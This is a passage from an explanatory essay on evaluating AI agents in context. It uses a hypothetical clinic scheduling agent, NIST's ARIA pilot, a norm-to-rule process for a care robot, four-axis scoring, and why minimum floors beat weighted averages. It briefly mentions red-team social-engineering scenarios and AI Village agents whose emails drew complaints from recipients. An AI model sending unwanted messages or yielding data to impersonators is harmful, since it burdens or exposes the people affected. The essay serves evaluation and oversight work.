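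The tests also gave conflicting results. The TV guide did best on scripted prompts and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did the reverse. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall et al., 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the application handles single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real use. It also notes that the meal planner's worst scores came from small samples. A clinic that got conflicting results like these would need to read the conversations before deciding which test to rely on.

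Reading them may not always settle whether an application broke one of its rules. Annotators who judged this answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The scores also have no margins of error, and NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each score is for a different task.

The clinic could copy the design fairly directly. Its red teamers might pose as a patient's husband and ask when her appointment is, or invent an emergency to jump the queue. Its field testers should include people who struggle to type. The clinic would also have to add a way to evaluate effects on the waiting list, because ARIA currently focuses on risks that appear in conversations with users and so does not cover the systemic layer of Weidinger and colleagues' framework.

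It might also change the order. *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens* argues that evaluators should observe real use early, before they fix their criteria. A small supervised trial could show the clinic that patients often try to move a relative's appointment, which nobody had thought to include in the scripted tests.

### One norm, from principle to test

An evaluator can also start from the norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a five-stage process for turning norms into rules precise enough for software to check. Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of the norms it should follow is respect for the person's autonomy, which passes through the stages as follows:

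1. The team lists what the robot can do. It can detect a person on the floor and call emergency support. Respect for autonomy suggests adding the ability to check whether the person agrees to the call.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others turn the principle into a rule. "Autonomy" is too abstract to program, so they use the person's assent as a proxy. When the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call for support within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes.
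3. Software checks the rule against the others and against the robot's purpose, and finds two faults, described below. The team revises the rule.
4. Engineers build the rule into the robot's training data and into a guardrail, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions.
5. Software checks a formal model of the robot's design against the rules. In the example, engineers have let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall. The checker produces a sequence of events in which the call comes too late, so the engineers have to change the design.

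The first fault in the third stage is a contradiction. Another rule requires the robot to call for support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03 and must not call before 12:04. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute. (Their text gives the original ban as three minutes, but the rule itself has four.)

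The second fault is more alarming. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would leave them on the floor. The revised rule therefore bans the call only if the person is responsive. This requires a new ability to test for responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

These checks catch mistakes that a committee could easily miss, but a consistent rule can still be a poor version of the norm. The revised rule protects a conscious adult's refusal of help for only 60 seconds, after which it no longer forbids the call. The team could instead have kept the four-minute ban and made an exception for smoke alarms. Either change removes the contradiction, but no software can determine which one respects the person more.

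*Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, separates three questions: whether the rules reflect what people need, whether the design respects the rules, and whether the system follows them in operation. Calinescu and colleagues' tools are best suited to the second question. A language model is harder to check this way than a robot's control logic, because nobody has a complete formal model of how a language model chooses its next step. A clinic could still verify the guardrail around the model, since the guardrail can be ordinary software.

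Suppose the clinic writes a rule that the agent may move any appointment on request, but needs a nurse's approval to move a follow-up after an abnormal scan. To obey, the agent has to know which appointments are such follow-ups. Giving it access to medical records would solve that problem but create a worse one, since the agent could then reveal a scan result to a patient's employer. The clinic could avoid this by having doctors mark these appointments "do not move" without giving a reason. The clinic can discover the problem by writing the rule precisely, without using any of the formal tools.

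If a team cannot find a workable combination of abilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the agent, and they count cancellation as a good outcome.

### Four axes

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, whose literature review found that technical measures dominate, propose scoring each agent from 0 to 1 on four axes:

- Technical (T): whether it completes its tasks accurately and efficiently
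- Human-centred (H): whether people can use it, work with it and trust it to the right degree
- Temporal (R): whether it stays reliable as conditions and users change
- Contextual (C): whether it fits the law, the risks, the economics and the workflow of its setting

An organisation starts with one basic measure per axis, adds measures specific to its field, runs a controlled pilot and then keeps reassessing the agent in use. A weighted average combines the results:

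U = w_T × T + w_H × H + w_R × R + w_C × C

The weights add up to 1. For critical uses, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest weights such as 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, in the order of the formula. In their example, an agent scores 0.9 on the technical axis but only 0.2 on the human-centred and temporal axes, with a reported total of 0.55. They do not state the agent's contextual score, which would have to be 0.76 to give that total. If it were 0, the total would be 0.36.

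The axes are easier to defend than the formula. They are a helpful checklist, particularly the temporal axis, which the other two procedures mostly leave to later monitoring.

### Fifty errors in two places

The rescheduling agent shows how much scores on the axes can differ. Suppose it handles 1,000 tasks a day at the parcel firm and another 1,000 at a large clinic, and succeeds at 95% of them in both places. Its technical score is then 0.95 at each, with 50 errors a day.

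| | Parcel firm | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors at 95% success | 50 | 50 |
| Share that people catch in time | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that remain | 5 | 30 |

These numbers are invented, but such a difference is plausible. A parcel customer who gets a confirmation for the wrong day will probably notice, because they chose the day themselves. If the agent gives a patient's slot to somebody else without sending a message, the patient may not find out until they arrive.

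The remaining errors are also worse at the clinic. Most of the parcel firm's five delay a delivery by a day, but one of the clinic's 30 might delay a patient's cancer treatment by a month. Counting errors therefore understates the difference in harm. The errors that patients miss may well include the most serious ones, since very ill people have less energy to check their messages.

If patients kept catching only 40% of errors, the clinic would need an agent with a success rate of about 99.2% to reduce uncaught errors to five a day. It could achieve the same result with its present agent by helping patients catch 90% of errors, perhaps by texting everyone whose appointment has changed and giving them a number to call. This is likely to be cheaper than waiting for a better model, but a benchmark score would not reflect the improvement.

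The clinic could find out its real numbers by having staff check 100 randomly chosen tasks each day, once patients have had time to complain about them. If 30 errors remain in every 1,000 tasks, staff would find about three a day, or 15 in a working week.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the evaluator gives the clinic's agent 0.95 on the technical axis, 0.80 on the human-centred axis, 0.90 on the temporal axis and, because of those 30 errors, 0.20 on the contextual axis. The clinic has decided that an agent needs 0.70 to pass.

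| Rule for combining the scores | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.71 | Pass |
| Average with Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' sample weights | 0.715 | Pass |
| Average with 0.27 on context and the rest shared equally | 0.699 | Fail |
| Floor of 0.50 on every axis | Context is 0.20 | Fail |

The agent's average score is high enough to pass because it is accurate, pleasant to use and stable, but these qualities don't help the patient whose treatment is late. With equal weights, an agent could score 0 on the contextual axis and still pass if it scored 1 on the other three.

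Changing the weights is not a reliable solution. Raising the weight on context from 0.25 to 0.27 reverses the verdict, and nobody could show that 0.27 is right and 0.25 is wrong. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could easily find weights to produce it.

A floor is a minimum score, and high scores elsewhere cannot make up for falling below it. NIST's use of the worst test result works similarly, as do Calinescu and colleagues' rules, since an agent that breaks one rule cannot compensate by following the others especially well.

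Floors can reject sound agents because scores contain error. An agent that deserves 0.52 may get 0.49. This risk grows with the number of floors. If a sound agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each of ten floors, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one. Floors also give no credit for being far above the minimum. It therefore makes sense to set only a few, retest an agent that narrowly misses one, and use the average to choose among the agents that pass.

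A floor can also be set on the wrong thing. The contextual axis includes both legal compliance and financial return, so an agent that broke the law but saved a lot of money could clear the 0.50 floor. The clinic should set its floors on specific matters, such as disclosing a diagnosis, instead of on whole axes.

### Which matters deserve a floor

Averaging is reasonable when the same person experiences both the benefit and the drawback. A patient may gladly accept a stiff tone to get an answer at midnight. Averaging is much less reasonable when one person benefits and another is harmed, as when the agent fills the clinic's appointment book by giving away the slots of people who reply slowly. Irreversible harm is another strong reason for a floor, because the clinic cannot make up for it later.

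By these tests, the clinic should probably have floors for delays to urgent care, disclosure of medical information and access to a human who can correct a mistake. Legal requirements are already floors. Speed, tone and cost can go into the average. The case for a floor on honesty about being software is less obvious, since a misled patient may lose nothing measurable, but the law often requires this honesty, and the survey by Eriksson and colleagues suggests that a benefit rarely makes up for apparent dishonesty.

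Some floors are too strict for a test to confirm that an agent meets them. Suppose the clinic decides that the agent must never move a marked appointment without approval, and the agent never does so in 300 test cases. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If 20 tasks a day concern marked appointments, a 1% rate would mean one wrongly moved every five days on average. The clinic would be much better protected if it removed the agent's permission to change those appointments and tested whether the restriction works.

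### Who should set the floors

According to Schwartz and colleagues, NIST's evaluations can inform an organisation's decisions, but NIST does not define thresholds. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme and that future versions will let agencies or industries adjust scores to their own tolerance for risk. Using an organisation's own tolerance works well when a firm is risking its own money, but for late appointments at a clinic, the tolerance of the affected patients matters more than the clinic's.

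Patients and people on the waiting list should therefore help to set the floors, together with doctors, who know which delays are dangerous. The EU's rights assessment, where it applies, leaves such consultation optional. But if every patient could add a floor, no agent would pass, so the clinic's managers have to make the final decision and answer for it. They should publish the floors before they see the agent's scores, because once the contract is signed they will be strongly tempted to decide that 0.20 is acceptable.

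People may still disagree about a floor after a fair discussion. Calinescu and colleagues list disagreement among stakeholders as one possible reason to cancel an agent. Cancelling the agent seems too strong a response to a dispute about its tone, but about right if the dispute is over who gets urgent care first.

### Cost, speed and independence

These procedures take a lot of work. The pilot scores that Greenberg and colleagues analyse cover only three chatbots, but they required opinions from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotators labelled 196 sessions. The researchers concede that such studies may need substantial investment at the start. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reply that basic measures cost little and that finding problems early often speeds up deployment. The first claim is plausible, but they give no figures for the second.

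The effort put into evaluation should depend on the stakes. The parcel firm could reasonably try its agent on a few hundred deliveries and read the complaints. A clinic with 30 uncaught errors a day has good reason to do more, and several clinics with similar patients could share the work of writing scenarios.

Slowness is harder to avoid. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that studying context manually does not scale and that automating the work loses detail. NIST published the pilot's results about 11 months after the design document, and a vendor could replace its model more than once in that time.

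If the model changes, the clinic can still keep its floors, rules and "do not move" marks, because they depend on its patients, not the software. It can rerun the scripted prompts and saved red-team attacks in a day, and repeat the field test if the results change or the agent gains new permissions. Another clinic may be able to reuse the test scripts, but it should ask its own patients which errors they would catch and which they could not forgive.

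Whoever pays the assessor can also influence the result without dishonesty, by deciding what to test. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes an outside company's test of a chatbot that answers customers' enquiries in several South-East Asian languages. The testers applied ten attack methods, but they built their prompts from 68 that the client had supplied, and the pilot covered only safety, with a focus on racial, cultural and religious harmony. Even an accurate result would not show whether the chatbot gives correct answers.

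Testing by a public body only partly solves this problem. NIST supplies its own testers and annotators but does not select the systems, so a company can decline to submit a weak product. The clinic could let patients' representatives choose some of the test scenarios, and could promise to publish the report whatever the result.

### Whether such procedures change decisions

There is very little evidence that these procedures change decisions about deployment. The ARIA pilot found problems such as unnatural dialogue and broken guardrails, but neither NIST's published results nor Greenberg and colleagues' analysis names a developer that fixed them or a buyer that changed its decision. In a worked example, Calinescu and colleagues show a rule being changed and a robot design failing a check, but they report no agent that anyone cancelled because of their process. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues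 have not published a case in which someone scored an agent on all four axes and acted on the total.

Pressure from the people affected has worked better. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts after a union took the bank to a tribunal, and AI Village restricted its agents' emails after recipients complained. But both organizations acted only after their decisions had upset people, and an evaluation in advance should prevent that.

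Evidence may be lacking partly because the methods are new. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment and covers agents. NIST's publications search page lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated 18 September 2026. Companies also rarely announce that they decided against a product, so some cancellations may have gone unreported.

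Deployers could produce better evidence with little effort. Before an evaluation starts, the clinic's managers could write down whether they intend to use the agent, with which permissions and for which appointments. After it ends, they could publish what they decided. If 50 clinics did this and none changed its plans, the evaluations would probably be a formality.
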